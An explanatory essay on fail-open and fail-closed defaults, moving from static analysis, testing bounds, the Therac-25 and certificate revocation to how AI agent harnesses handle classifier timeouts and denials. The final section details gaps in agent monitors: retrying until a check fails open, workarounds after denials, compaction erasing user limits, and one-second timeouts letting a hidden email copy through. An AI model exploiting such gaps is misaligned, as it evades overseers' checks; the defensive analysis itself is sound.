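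In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan and eight colleagues (2015) wrote that every realistic tool they knew of for analyzing whole programs was deliberately unsound somewhere. They proposed the word "soundy" for an analyzer that handles most of a language soundly but deliberately skips a few features that experts know to be difficult. They thought this was often a reasonable choice. A tool that suggests code completions or searches for bugs is useful even if it misses some cases.

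Livshits and colleagues objected that papers often mention skipped language features only in passing, so a casual reader may conclude that the analysis is sound. Readers learn little from an accurate statement such as "sound except for `eval`", since very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`. Java has a comparable feature called reflection, which lets a program choose which code to call while it is running. An analyzer that ignores reflection would probably miss most of the code in Eclipse, a large programming tool. Livshits and colleagues asked researchers to explain what their tools leave out and to measure how much the omissions matter for the programs they test.

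Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist who designs programming languages, was more reluctant to give up soundness. He argued in *Communications of the ACM* that missing an error is generally worse than raising a false alarm, but he accepted that developers build an analyzer in stages and that early versions may have to skip reflection and similar features.

DO-333, the aviation industry's standard for formal methods, is stricter. A method counts as formal analysis only if it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true", as quoted in Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*. An analyzer that ignores `eval` and reports "no errors" does not meet this definition. It might meet it by reporting "no errors in any run that does not use `eval`", because that claim can be true even when the broader one is false. Someone would still have to deal with the runs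 that use `eval`.

Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, made the kind of measurement called for in the statement. They studied Clousot, a commercial analyzer for Microsoft's .NET platform, and spent two years collecting the assumptions it makes without checking. For example, Clousot assumes that adding 1 to a number always produces a larger number, although adding 1 to the largest number that fits in the available space wraps around to a large negative one. Clousot also skips the code a program runs to recover from an error.

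The team inserted run-time tests for most of these assumptions into six open-source projects and ran the projects' own test suites. Clousot had analyzed 33% of the methods (small units of code) soundly. In the others, it had relied on unproved assumptions, which turned out to be false in 2–26% of the methods. The team then read the affected methods and found no error that Clousot had missed because of a false assumption.

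This is good evidence that Clousot's shortcuts do little harm in ordinary development, but weaker evidence about attacks. Developers mostly write tests for the inputs they expect, while an attacker may deliberately supply a number that is too large. Attackers can also hide harmful code in the features that analyzers skip. *Systematic Evaluation of the Unsoundness of Call Graph Construction Algorithms for Java* (2018) notes that malware often uses reflection to conceal its purpose, so an analysis that leaves out reflection is of limited use against it. A shortcut that is sensible in a tool that helps programmers find their own mistakes may therefore be dangerous in one that screens other people's programs.

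### What 3,000 clean tests show

When a verifier has covered only part of a program, random testing is an obvious way to cover the rest. If the program passes all of *n* independent random tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.1% after 3,000 tests.

To see why, suppose the program fails on 0.1% of inputs. It then passes a single random test with probability 0.999, and 3,000 in a row with probability 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. If the failure rate were higher, 3,000 passes in a row would be even less likely. In general, the bound after *n* passed tests is the rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, and since *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, *p* is about 3/*n*.

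The rule is popular in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

Even a bound of 0.1% would allow a service that handles a million inputs a day to fail on 1,000 of them every day. To get the bound down to one in a million, the operator would need three million clean tests. If a test fails and the programmers fix the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

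The tests must also be independent, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose a tester produces 3,000 test documents by making 100 slightly different copies of each of 30 originals. If all copies of an original behave alike, the tester has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is 10%.

The formula doesn't cover inputs unlike the ones in the tests. If a tester runs the faulty loop 3,000 times with between 1 and 10 repetitions, because customers have never asked for more, every test passes. The bound of 0.1% is correct as long as customers keep asking for 1 to 10 repetitions, but the program fails every time a customer asks for 11. If the tester had chosen numbers between 1 and 20, about half the tests would have failed.

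If a checker can only handle files up to 10 MB, excellent test results for those files don't cover larger ones. Only tests on larger files can give a bound for them, and because the checker can't process those files, the tester needs another way to tell whether they are harmful.

An attacker can defeat the formula even within the tested range. Suppose a program works correctly unless a certain input field contains the number 3,141,592,653, in which case it deletes the user's files. The field can hold about 4.3 billion values, so 3,000 random tests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the dangerous one. The tester correctly concludes that the failure rate for random inputs is below 0.1%, but an attacker who knows the number can make the program fail every time by entering it.

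Bounded model checking would easily find this fault if it occurs early in a run, because the solver searches for a value that causes an error instead of guessing one. Random testing can test much longer runs, but only with a small sample of values. The two methods therefore complement each other, although both could miss a fault that requires a rare value and a long run.

Checking a random part of an input can also help the defender, provided the attacker can't predict which part. Suppose an attacker puts one harmful file into an archive of 12,000. If the scanner always checks the first 10,000, the attacker puts the file last and is never caught. If the scanner picks 10,000 files at random, it checks the harmful one 83% of the time. The attacker's best response is to make the archive bigger. In an archive of a million files, the scanner would check the harmful one only 1% of the time, so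 the operator also needs to limit the archive's size.

### What each method guarantees

The guarantees below assume that the tools themselves work correctly.

| Method and result | What a user can rely on | What a user cannot rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking; all checks pass, including unwinding assertions | No run contains an error of the kinds checked | Absence of other kinds of error |
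| Bounded model checking; only an unwinding assertion fails | No error of the kinds checked in runs within the bound | Anything about longer runs |
| Bounded model checking without unwinding assertions; all checks pass | The same, if the user knows the bound | "Success" as a statement about the whole program, including code after a long loop |
| Conditional model checking | The program is safe in every run that meets the condition | Other runs, until another tool checks them or the program blocks them |
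| Hybrid type checking | The program stops before it breaks a stated rule | That the program will finish its work |
| Isolation | Damage stays inside the boundary, as long as the boundary holds | Anything inside the boundary, or results that somebody takes out of it |
| Soundy analysis | The result holds for runs that avoid the skipped features | Runs that use those features, which may be most of them |
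| *n* independent random tests without a failure | With 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/*n* for inputs drawn in the same way | Inputs of another kind, or inputs that an opponent chooses |

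## Accidents, attackers and the cost of each mistake

A mail system that can neither split a 14 MB document nor open it in isolation still has to deliver it, refuse it or ask somebody. The best choice depends on how likely the document is to be harmful and how much damage each mistake would do.

### The break-even point

Let *p* be the probability that an unchecked input is harmful, *L* the loss if the system lets a harmful input through, and *B* the loss if it blocks a harmless one. Passing the input costs *pL* on average, because the loss occurs only if the input is harmful. Refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, because refusing a harmful input costs nothing. Refusing is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

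*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose that blocking a harmless document costs a company $10 in delay and phone calls, and that an infection costs $100,000. Blocking and passing then cost the same on average when about one document in 10,000 is harmful (10/100,010). If one oversized document in a million is harmful, passing costs an average of 10 cents per document and blocking costs about $10, so the company should fail open. But if attackers learn that the company delivers large files unscanned, and the harmful share rises to one in 1,000, passing costs $100 per document while blocking still costs about $10, so the company should fail closed.

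A second line of defense raises the break-even point, the share of large files that are harmful at which the company would lose about the same whether it passed large files or refused them. If antivirus software on the employees' computers independently catches nine in ten harmful files, the average loss from a miss falls to $10,000 and the break-even point rises to about one in 1,000.

The company could also ask the recipient. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the recipient did equally well with documents, and one in 1,000 was harmful, her misses would cost an average of $86.40 per document, plus the value of her time. That is a little better than passing everything and far worse than refusing. If only one in a million was harmful, asking her would prevent less than two cents of harm per document, barely enough to pay for the time she spent reading the question.

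Asking an employee is most likely to be worthwhile near the break-even point, where passing and refusing each cost about $10. An employee who catches 13.6% of harmful documents then saves the company $1.36 per question compared with passing or refusing without asking. If her time costs $60 an hour, asking is worthwhile only if she answers in less than 82 seconds. An employee who catches half could spend up to five minutes. Both limits are shorter if the employee sometimes rejects harmless documents.

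### What the averages leave out

The formula calculates the cost of one input at a time, but a single fault can push every input over the limit at once, as an oversized configuration file did at Cloudflare. At $10 a document, blocking 20 documents on 20 different days might cost a company $200, but blocking all its mail for a day could cost much more than $10 a message, because asking for another copy, the usual remedy, no longer works.

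Comparing average costs also makes sense only if many small savings can make up for a rare large loss. If one document in a million is harmful, a company that lets a million documents through avoids nearly $10 million in false blocks and has a 63% chance of at least one infection. Those savings would easily cover the $100,000 cost of an infection. But no amount of saved time makes up for a death, and a small company may not survive a loss that a large one could absorb.

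The most serious difficulty is that *p* depends on the rule, because attackers adapt to it. A company's past records don't show how attackers would respond to a new rule, and records from a system that fails closed can be especially misleading. Once attackers find that large files never get through, they stop sending them. Nearly every file the system refuses is then harmless, which makes the rule look wasteful. If the company relaxes the rule, attackers have a reason to send large files again.

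### A counter that returned to zero

An open default can also do harm when nobody is attacking. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine sold by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

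An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented dangerous settings. The Therac-25 relied more on software for this. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. It gave no reason for the number and apparently considered only hardware failures. At that probability, even a $10 million loss has an expected cost of only four cents, so anyone who trusted the figure would have thought an extra interlock a waste of money.

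A turntable inside the machine moved different equipment into the path of the beam. For X-ray treatment, it put a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient. In the "field light" position, a mirror reflected ordinary light to show the operator where the beam would fall. The beam was never supposed to come on in that position.

On 17 January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, was due to receive 86 rads of radiation. The operator turned the table to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the table back.

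During preparation for a treatment, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. A second routine checked the position of the equipment unless the counter was at zero, which meant that the settings were consistent. But the counter occupied a single byte, which can only hold numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command at one of those moments, and the software skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the mirror still in place.

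The console showed no dose, and the machine paused after five or six seconds. The operator pressed a key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

Probably nobody at AECL decided that the machine should fail open when the counter overflowed. It did so because the programmer had chosen zero to mean "go ahead", and a counter that overflows returns to zero. The overflow came from a counter inside the checker rather than from a large input, so the accident doesn't show how often oversized inputs are harmful. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on every pass. Leveson and Turner describe the fault as a timing problem between tasks running at once, but a course handout from NYU (2026) reproduces it in a few lines of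 sequential code.

The machine stopped and left the decision to a person, who let it continue. Operators had learned to expect harmless pauses. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in a different overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them. In November 1985, Canadian regulators had asked AECL to make certain dose faults end the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three. If the first pause in Yakima had ended the treatment, the patient would have received about half the dose.

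After the Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. AECL added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation, and a separate sensor and interlock for the turntable. The Therac-20 had related software faults, but they had injured nobody because its hardware interlocks still worked. Independent safeguards like these reduce the loss from a miss even when nobody has a reliable estimate of *p*.

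### Web certificates that browsers could not check

For years, web browsers failed open on a check that attackers could block. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that links its name to a cryptographic key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. If somebody steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check for revocation by asking the authority's server, usually through a protocol called OCSP. If the server didn't answer, they accepted the certificate anyway, which engineers call "soft-fail".

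Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome at Google, compared this check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. He explained that an attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the website to use a stolen key. An attacker who can do that can usually block the query to the authority as well, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

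A check can work 99% of the time and still be useless, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one connection in a million is an attack with a revoked certificate, and 1% of honest connections get no answer from the authority. The attacker always blocks the query. Out of a million connections, about 10,000 honest ones and the single attack get no answer, and the browser accepts them all. The chance that an unanswered connection is an attack is therefore about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for all connections. The break-even formula should use this higher figure as *p*, because the browser only needs a default when the check fails.

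Failing closed would have stopped the attack but also blocked the 10,000 honest connections. Langley gave several reasons why browser makers thought this too disruptive in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Network errors are common. Hotel wireless networks often make guests log in on a secure page while blocking every other site, including the authority's, so failing closed would have kept guests from ever logging in. An attacker could also have taken many websites offline by overloading one authority's server. The cost of false blocks, like *p*, can therefore rise when attackers adapt to the rule.

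Langley reported that even successful checks took a median of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second. Each query also revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting. Chrome stopped making these queries by default in most cases.

Others thought that soft-fail was still worth having. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* points out that not every attacker is well placed enough to defeat it. Langley had considered attackers who can redirect a website's traffic but cannot block queries to the authority. These attackers can present a signed reply that the authority issued before the revocation, since such replies typically stay valid for some days. They can also obtain new certificates, because authorities often verify ownership by looking for a special page on the site, which the attacker now controls.

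This reply is convincing for websites, but Langley accepted that soft-fail is useful for signed programs. An attacker can email a malicious program without controlling the recipient's network, and so usually can't block the check. The open default therefore helps mainly against attackers who can't make the check fail.

### Sending the answers in advance

Chrome replaced the online queries with a list of important revocations that Google sends to browsers ahead of time. An attacker can defeat a query by blocking it only during the attack, but defeating the list requires blocking the victim's updates continuously from the moment of the revocation.

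The list was incomplete because a complete one would have been too large. Google had hoped to include only revocations that mattered for security, but authorities mostly didn't separate these from routine ones. In *CRLite*, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, counted about 35,000 entries in Chrome's list, roughly 1% of four million revocations. A complete set of the authorities' own lists came to 300 MB, too much for every browser to download each day.

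CRLite reduces this to an average of 300 kB a day. It starts with a filter, a compressed table that recognizes every revoked certificate but also wrongly flags some valid ones. Public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, so Mozilla can find the wrongly flagged ones in advance and supply a second table that corrects the errors. Firefox looks up each certificate on the user's computer, so it doesn't have to wait for a server or tell anyone which site the user is visiting. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that it reached Android with version 145.

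A local list can be out of date, and it can't cover a certificate that is missing from the logs. Firefox updates its data every 12 hours, so it may accept a certificate that the authority revoked that morning. This gap is much smaller than the one Langley described, but browser makers still have to decide what to do when the data is missing or very old.

Another approach is to make certificates expire so quickly that revocation hardly matters. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, made 160-hour certificates generally available in January 2026 (McPherrin, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, 2026). According to ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, these certificates don't contain an address for checking revocation. The browser only has to compare the expiry date with its clock, which doesn't require a network connection. Someone who steals the key can use it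 for less than a week, compared with up to 90 days for the authority's standard certificates.

Short-lived certificates are optional, but the lifetimes of other certificates are shrinking too. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce its standard lifetime to 45 days over the next few years. The industry's maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026 and will be 47 days by 2029, as Helme notes in *Blink and you'll miss them* (2026).

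However, if a website's owner forgets to renew its certificate, the site stops working for visitors even though it isn't dangerous. In TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day SSL/TLS certificates*, an officer of Sectigo predicted a wave of outages when the first 200-day certificates ran out. Sectigo sells certificates, so it has an interest in the subject, but he was right that the new maximum roughly doubles the number of renewals. Website owners can avoid most of the risk by automating renewals, but small businesses are less likely to have done so.

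### Eight guessable keys

In October 2026, a failure at the Indian certificate authority eMudhra tested how quickly software could stop trusting a bad certificate. Eight of its certificates had private keys that were numbers smaller than 256, including one that was 4. Six of the eight could be used to vouch for any website. Anyone could work out the keys from the public certificates in under a second, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026).

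A researcher reported the keys on 17 October. Chrome blocked the certificates 100 minutes after Google received the report, and Mozilla took just under three hours, according to OKDIARIO's *La clave secreta era el número 4* (2026). Mozilla pushed the block to browsers through a list called OneCRL, which takes effect without a browser update or restart.

Other software was slower to reject the compromised certificates. Many programs check certificates with the OpenSSL library, which doesn't look for revocations by default. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* reports that curl, a widely used download tool, still accepted the certificates on macOS after Apple had blocked them. In an analysis Cloudflare published on 30 October, more than half of its test connections from large networks still succeeded with the compromised certificates.

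Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the keys against its services. It counted about 22,000 connection attempts in a week, but two-thirds were to sites built to test for the problem, and most of the others seemed to come from odd server configurations. So even when anyone could have forged a certificate, *p* may have been low for an ordinary connection. But Cloudflare only began counting after the news was public, and nobody knows whether an attacker used the keys in the 17 months before.

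Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has since begun to add checks for revoked certificates. Help Net Security's *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* (2026) describes a test in which curl on the previous release connected to a server with a revoked certificate, while curl on Ubuntu 26.10 refused. The new release uses CRLite data and refreshes it every six hours. A new machine fails open for a short time, because curl accepts revoked certificates until the first download finishes. The developers plan to add the check to OpenSSL in Ubuntu 27.04, which would extend it to most of the more than 1,000 packages that use the library directly. According to *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026), the project behind the check has also added a setting for how to respond to missing data to its component for Rust programs.

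Failing closed becomes easier to justify as such checks become more reliable. Suppose local data cuts the share of honest connections without an answer from 1% to 0.01%, while one connection in a million is still an attack that blocks the check. Refusing unanswered connections then blocks about 100 honest connections per million, down from 10,000. The chance that an unanswered connection is an attack also rises, from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, because honest failures are rarer.

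### Checks that always finish

Designers can sometimes avoid the choice between failing open and failing closed by changing what the checker has to do. CRLite works because a browser needs only a yes or no about each certificate, so Mozilla can leave out nearly everything else in the authorities' lists. The operator of a mail system could similarly ask suppliers to send a catalogue as plain text and small pictures, without the embedded programs and attachments that a document file can contain. The scanner would then have less to read, and the content would be easier to judge.

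The early Berkeley Packet Filter, the predecessor of eBPF, applied this idea to programs. Its programs could only jump forward, so each instruction ran at most once, and a program of 4,096 instructions had to end within 4,096 steps. They also had no pointers to track, so the kernel could check a program in a single pass without following every path. Allowing only forward jumps ruled out loops, and developers eventually wanted programs that did more than filter packets. eBPF gave them a richer language, but its verifier can reach its limit before it finishes checking a program.

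In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a way to keep the richer language. In their method, proof-carrying code, the sender of a program supplies a mathematical proof that it obeys the receiver's safety rules. The receiver only has to check that each step of the proof follows from the ones before, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

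The loop in the CBMC example writes to an array with elements numbered 0 to 9. If the program first makes sure that the requested number of writes, *n*, is at most 10, and then repeats the loop while a counter *i* is less than *n*, the sender can state that *i* is never negative and *n* is never more than 10. The receiver checks that this statement is true when the loop starts, that one repetition cannot make it false, and that it keeps the next write inside the array. The counter starts at 0, and each repetition adds 1 to it and leaves *n* unchanged, so the statement stays true. A write happens only when *i* is less than *n*, so *i* is at most 9. These three checks cover every repetition and would take no longer for an array of ten million elements, whereas a checker that followed the loop step by step would have to follow ten million repetitions.

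If an attacker changes the program in transit, the receiver either finds that the proof no longer matches it or accepts a changed program that still obeys the rules. Making the program enormous doesn't help the attacker, because the receiver refuses any program without a valid proof, whatever its size. The receiver can still limit the length of proofs, but a sender whose proof is too long can look for a shorter one.

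The sender, who knows the program best, therefore does most of the work. The receiver will still reject some safe programs, because no method can find a proof for every safe program and a small developer may lack the skill or tools to produce proofs. The proof also covers only the rules the receiver has written down. This is manageable for a rule such as "never write outside the array", but a supplier could not prove that a 14 MB catalogue is harmless without a precise definition of a harmless document.

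## What AI agents do when their checker gives no answer

Harmless behavior by an AI agent is about as hard to define as a harmless document. Nobody can write a precise rule for what a user would have wanted, so companies use classifiers to check their agents' actions. A classifier can time out, lose its connection or receive a conversation too long to process. The agent's software then needs a rule for whether to allow the action.

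### Whether agents need a stricter default

One reason to be stricter with agents is that they retry. Suppose a checker blocks a dangerous command whenever it answers, but 1% of checks get no answer. If the system fails open, a person who tries the command once has a 1% chance of getting it through. An agent that keeps trying, perhaps because it mistakes each refusal for a glitch, has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. If the system stops the agent after three denials in a row, the chance is about 3%. If the system fails closed, the command never gets through.

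Agents also often work unattended. If a system fails open and prints a warning, a developer who is watching can step in, but a developer who left the agent running overnight won't see the warning until after it has acted. The owner of a leaked key can still revoke it, but nobody can unsend an email or restore a deleted database without a backup.

The main argument against a closed default is that it can stall long jobs. Suppose an overnight job needs 500 checked actions and 1% of checks get no answer. If the first unanswered check ended the job, the job would finish less than 1% of the time. If the system retries each unanswered check once, and the failures are independent, the job finishes 95% of the time. With two retries, it almost always finishes. A closed default is therefore practical when failures are brief, but retrying doesn't help during an hour-long outage or when the conversation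 is too long for the classifier.

If a checker times out and the agent learns only that its action was "denied", it may look for another way to get the same result when it only needed to wait. Its user may also switch the check off, as GitLab's customer did when secret scanning timed out. The vendors' documentation gives no figures for how often this happens. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their agents when a refusal is not a judgment about the action.

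A closed default doesn't have to stop everything. In Claude Code's auto mode, most file reads and most edits inside the user's project skip the classifier, so an agent can continue with them during an outage. Deployments and most other shell commands have to wait. This division seems sensible because a delayed deployment usually does less harm than a wrong one, and an unchecked file read rarely does damage by itself.

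### Claude Code without a verdict

Claude Code's Manual mode asks the user before most actions but lets the agent run commands that only read, such as listing a folder. To identify these commands, the software parses each one, or breaks it into parts. According to Anthropic, it asks for approval if it can't parse the whole command, and it always asks if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. That is about three pages of text, so the user may not be able to check the command either, but she can refuse it and ask the agent for a shorter one.

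In auto mode, the classifier decides whether an action runs, and an action without a verdict normally doesn't. If the classifier is overloaded or unreachable, Claude receives a message saying so and usually retries on its own. If the retries keep failing, Anthropic advises users to continue with read-only tasks and come back to the action later.

If a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation, retrying won't help, because the same text will trigger the filter again. Claude Code then tells Claude that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should go on with other tasks. Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code sent the same message as for a real block and counted these refusals toward the limit on repeated blocks, so an agent could reach the limit without proposing anything dangerous.

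Anthropic is moving the check to its own servers, where it runs as part of the agent's ordinary requests to the model. If the server doesn't review a session, Claude Code falls back to its own classifier. If the server reviews the session but gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it ends the agent's turn. Before version 2.1.280, it denied each such action immediately and never ended the turn. If 1% of checks failed at random, ten failures in a row would almost never happen, so reaching ten almost certainly means something needs repair.

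A verdict can also stop applying before the action runs. Users can install hooks, small scripts that may change a command before it runs. If a hook changes a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the command because the review covered only the original version.

Actual blocks count toward separate limits of three in a row or 20 in a session, which Anthropic doesn't let users change. At the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic measured, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false blocks. Three false blocks in a row are more likely to share a cause, and Anthropic says the classifier usually lacks information about the user's systems.

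In Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action. This can prevent an overnight run from being cut short, but an agent whose actions the classifier keeps blocking can also go on proposing new ones all night.

### When the conversation outgrows the classifier

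The classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so its copy of the conversation grows more slowly than the agent's, but a long session can still exceed the classifier's context window. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), on 14 April 2026 the company fixed a fault that made Claude Code ask for permission to start a subagent (a second agent with its own task) whenever the conversation was too long for the classifier.

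When a conversation is too long for its safety classifier to check, Claude Code usually compacts it by replacing older messages with a shorter summary. The action that exceeded the limit doesn't run, and Claude is told that the action wasn't reviewed. If compaction succeeds, later actions fit within the classifier's window again. If Claude Code can't compact the conversation on its own, it shows the user an ordinary permission prompt for the action. In an unattended run with no way to ask the user, the action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

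Compaction can also remove limits that the user has stated. The classifier treats these limits as reasons to block, but it has to find them in the conversation each time. Suppose a developer writes, "Don't push anything until I've reviewed it," and compaction later removes that message. Auto mode normally allows an agent to push changes to the project it is working on, so the classifier could approve a push that the developer had forbidden.

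Anthropic warns about this in its documentation. For the developer, the effect is much like silent truncation, because she gets no notice at the time of the push that her instruction is gone.

For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code stores outside the conversation. The developer could also write an "ask" rule, so that a push triggers a prompt even in auto mode. In April 2026 Anthropic released a security fix for deny rules that had failed to match some forms of a command. Because these rules depend on a command's wording, Anthropic suggests a sandbox for file and network limits that must always hold.

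According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's classifier reviews a subagent's task before the subagent starts, its actions as it works, and finally its work and its report to the main agent. If the classifier is unavailable for the final review, Claude Code still delivers the report, but adds a note that the main agent should verify the work before acting on it.

This is failing open, but with a warning note attached. The danger is limited because the classifier has already checked the subagent's riskier actions and will also check whatever the main agent does next. But the report may contain a serious mistake or instructions planted by an attacker, and the note helps only if the main agent, a language model, acts on it.

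### Denials and timeouts in Codex

OpenAI's Codex gives the agent different instructions after a denial and after a timeout. After a denial, the agent must not use a workaround to get the same result. It may continue only with a substantially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI doesn't state outright that the action stays blocked after a timeout, but the message would make little sense if the action had gone ahead.

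Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews of that turn. An agent that repeatedly gets two denials and then an approval never reaches three in a row, but its tenth denial comes at the 14th review. In Claude Code, the same pattern would reach the limit of 20 blocks at the 29th checked action.

The two systems differ more when blocks are rare. If the reviewer denies every tenth action, Codex counts only five denials in any 50 reviews and never interrupts. Claude Code counts blocks over the whole session, so it stops to ask the user after 200 checked actions. Its rule brings a person into long sessions even if the agent is behaving no worse than before, which is useful only if somebody is there to answer.

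A Codex user can approve a denied action, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse it.

### Added checks that fail open

The checks that by default let an agent proceed when they give no answer are mostly ones that companies add to an agent built by somebody else. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents, can connect an agent to an outside threat detection system. Before the agent uses a tool, it sends that system the user's request, recent messages, earlier tool outputs and the planned action. If no answer arrives within one second, the agent goes ahead. *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (Visual Studio Magazine, September 2025) described this behavior, and Microsoft still documents it as the default, although an administrator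 can choose to block the action instead.

In an example from Microsoft's developer guide, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent plans to send a hidden copy to an unknown outside address. The detection system notices the address and answers "block". If that answer took 1.1 seconds, it would miss the one-second limit, and under the default setting the agent would already be sending the email.

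When the outside detection system blocks an action, the user sees a notice. If the system is Microsoft Defender, it also raises a security alert, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Microsoft's instructions don't mention a notice for a timeout, though an administrator might find the timeout in the audit logs, which cover every interaction with the detection system. Copilot Studio also has built-in protection against prompt injection, so an agent still has some protection when the outside check times out.

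OpenAI's Guardrails library lets developers attach checks to their own applications, including agents. If a check fails to run, the library by default reports that the check found nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives the example of an invalid model name. This is worse than a timeout, which leaves only one request unchecked, because a mistyped model name leaves every request unchecked until the developer notices. She may not notice for a long time, since the result looks the same as when a check runs and finds nothing.

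With the strict setting, the library raises an error instead, and she would probably find the typo in her first test. OpenAI calls the open default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict setting "Fail-Secure Mode". In the older engineering sense, the open mode is fail-safe only if stopping the application would do more harm than running it unchecked.

Cisco's DefenseClaw adds checks to agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. A script sends each planned action to a gateway, a separate program that checks whether to allow it. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes one setting for when the gateway's response is unusable and another for when the script can't reach the gateway or gets a server error. By default, the action goes ahead in both cases, and the script prints a warning.

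Cisco argues that blocking a developer's tools because the gateway is restarting would be worse than a brief gap in monitoring. It also says that an unusable answer probably means the system is misconfigured, and that failing closed would make this impossible to ignore. By that reasoning, the default should be to fail closed on unusable answers, because a misconfiguration, unlike a restart, lasts until somebody fixes it.

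Cisco nevertheless recommends the open setting for laptops and for automated build systems, where often nobody is watching for warnings. For strictly run production systems, it recommends failing closed on unusable answers. For regulated systems that several customers share, it recommends failing closed on both kinds of failure.

DefenseClaw also has an older failure setting that defaults to "closed", but the scripts ignore it. An administrator who checks only that setting could think the system fails closed when it actually fails open. Cisco warns about this in its documentation and labels the setting in its configuration editor.

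Anthropic and OpenAI supply both the agent and its reviewer, so they can repair an outage themselves. A customer whose agents stop because another company's checker is restarting may remove that checker, which probably explains many of the defaults that let agents continue when a check fails. But a plugin that connects OpenClaw to Prisma AIRS, a commercial scanning service, blocks messages by default when a scan fails, according to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*.

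The table shows the documented behavior of each product. "None described" means that the vendor's documentation mentions no such setting or notice.

| Product | What triggers the fallback | Default | Setting to change it | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | A command it can't fully parse, or one over 10,000 characters | Asks the user | None described for commands over the limit; users can switch modes | The user |
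| Claude Code, auto mode | No verdict from the classifier or server | Action doesn't run | None described; users can switch modes | Claude; the user sees a short "Not run" line in interactive sessions |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Conversation too long for the classifier, and compaction isn't possible | Asks the user; if unattended, the action doesn't run | None described; users can switch modes | The user, or Claude if unattended |
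| Claude Code, subagent's report | Classifier unavailable for the final review | Delivers the report with a note | None described | The main agent |
| Codex, Auto-review | Review times out | Action apparently doesn't run | None described | The agent, in a different message from a denial |
| Copilot Studio, outside threat detection | No decision within one second, or an error | Action runs | Yes, to block | None described; audit logs cover interactions with the outside system |
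| OpenAI Guardrails | A check fails to run | Counts as "nothing found" | Yes, to raise an error | None described by default; the application in strict mode |
| DefenseClaw, unusable answer | Malformed or incomplete reply from the gateway | Action runs | Yes, to block | Warning in the program's error output, plus a log entry |
| DefenseClaw, no connection | Gateway unreachable or reporting a server error | Action runs | Yes, through a separate setting | Warning in the program's error output |
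| Prisma AIRS plugin for OpenClaw | Scan fails or times out | Blocks | Yes, to allow | Varies; for outgoing messages, an error replaces the content |

### Emergency actions under a closed default

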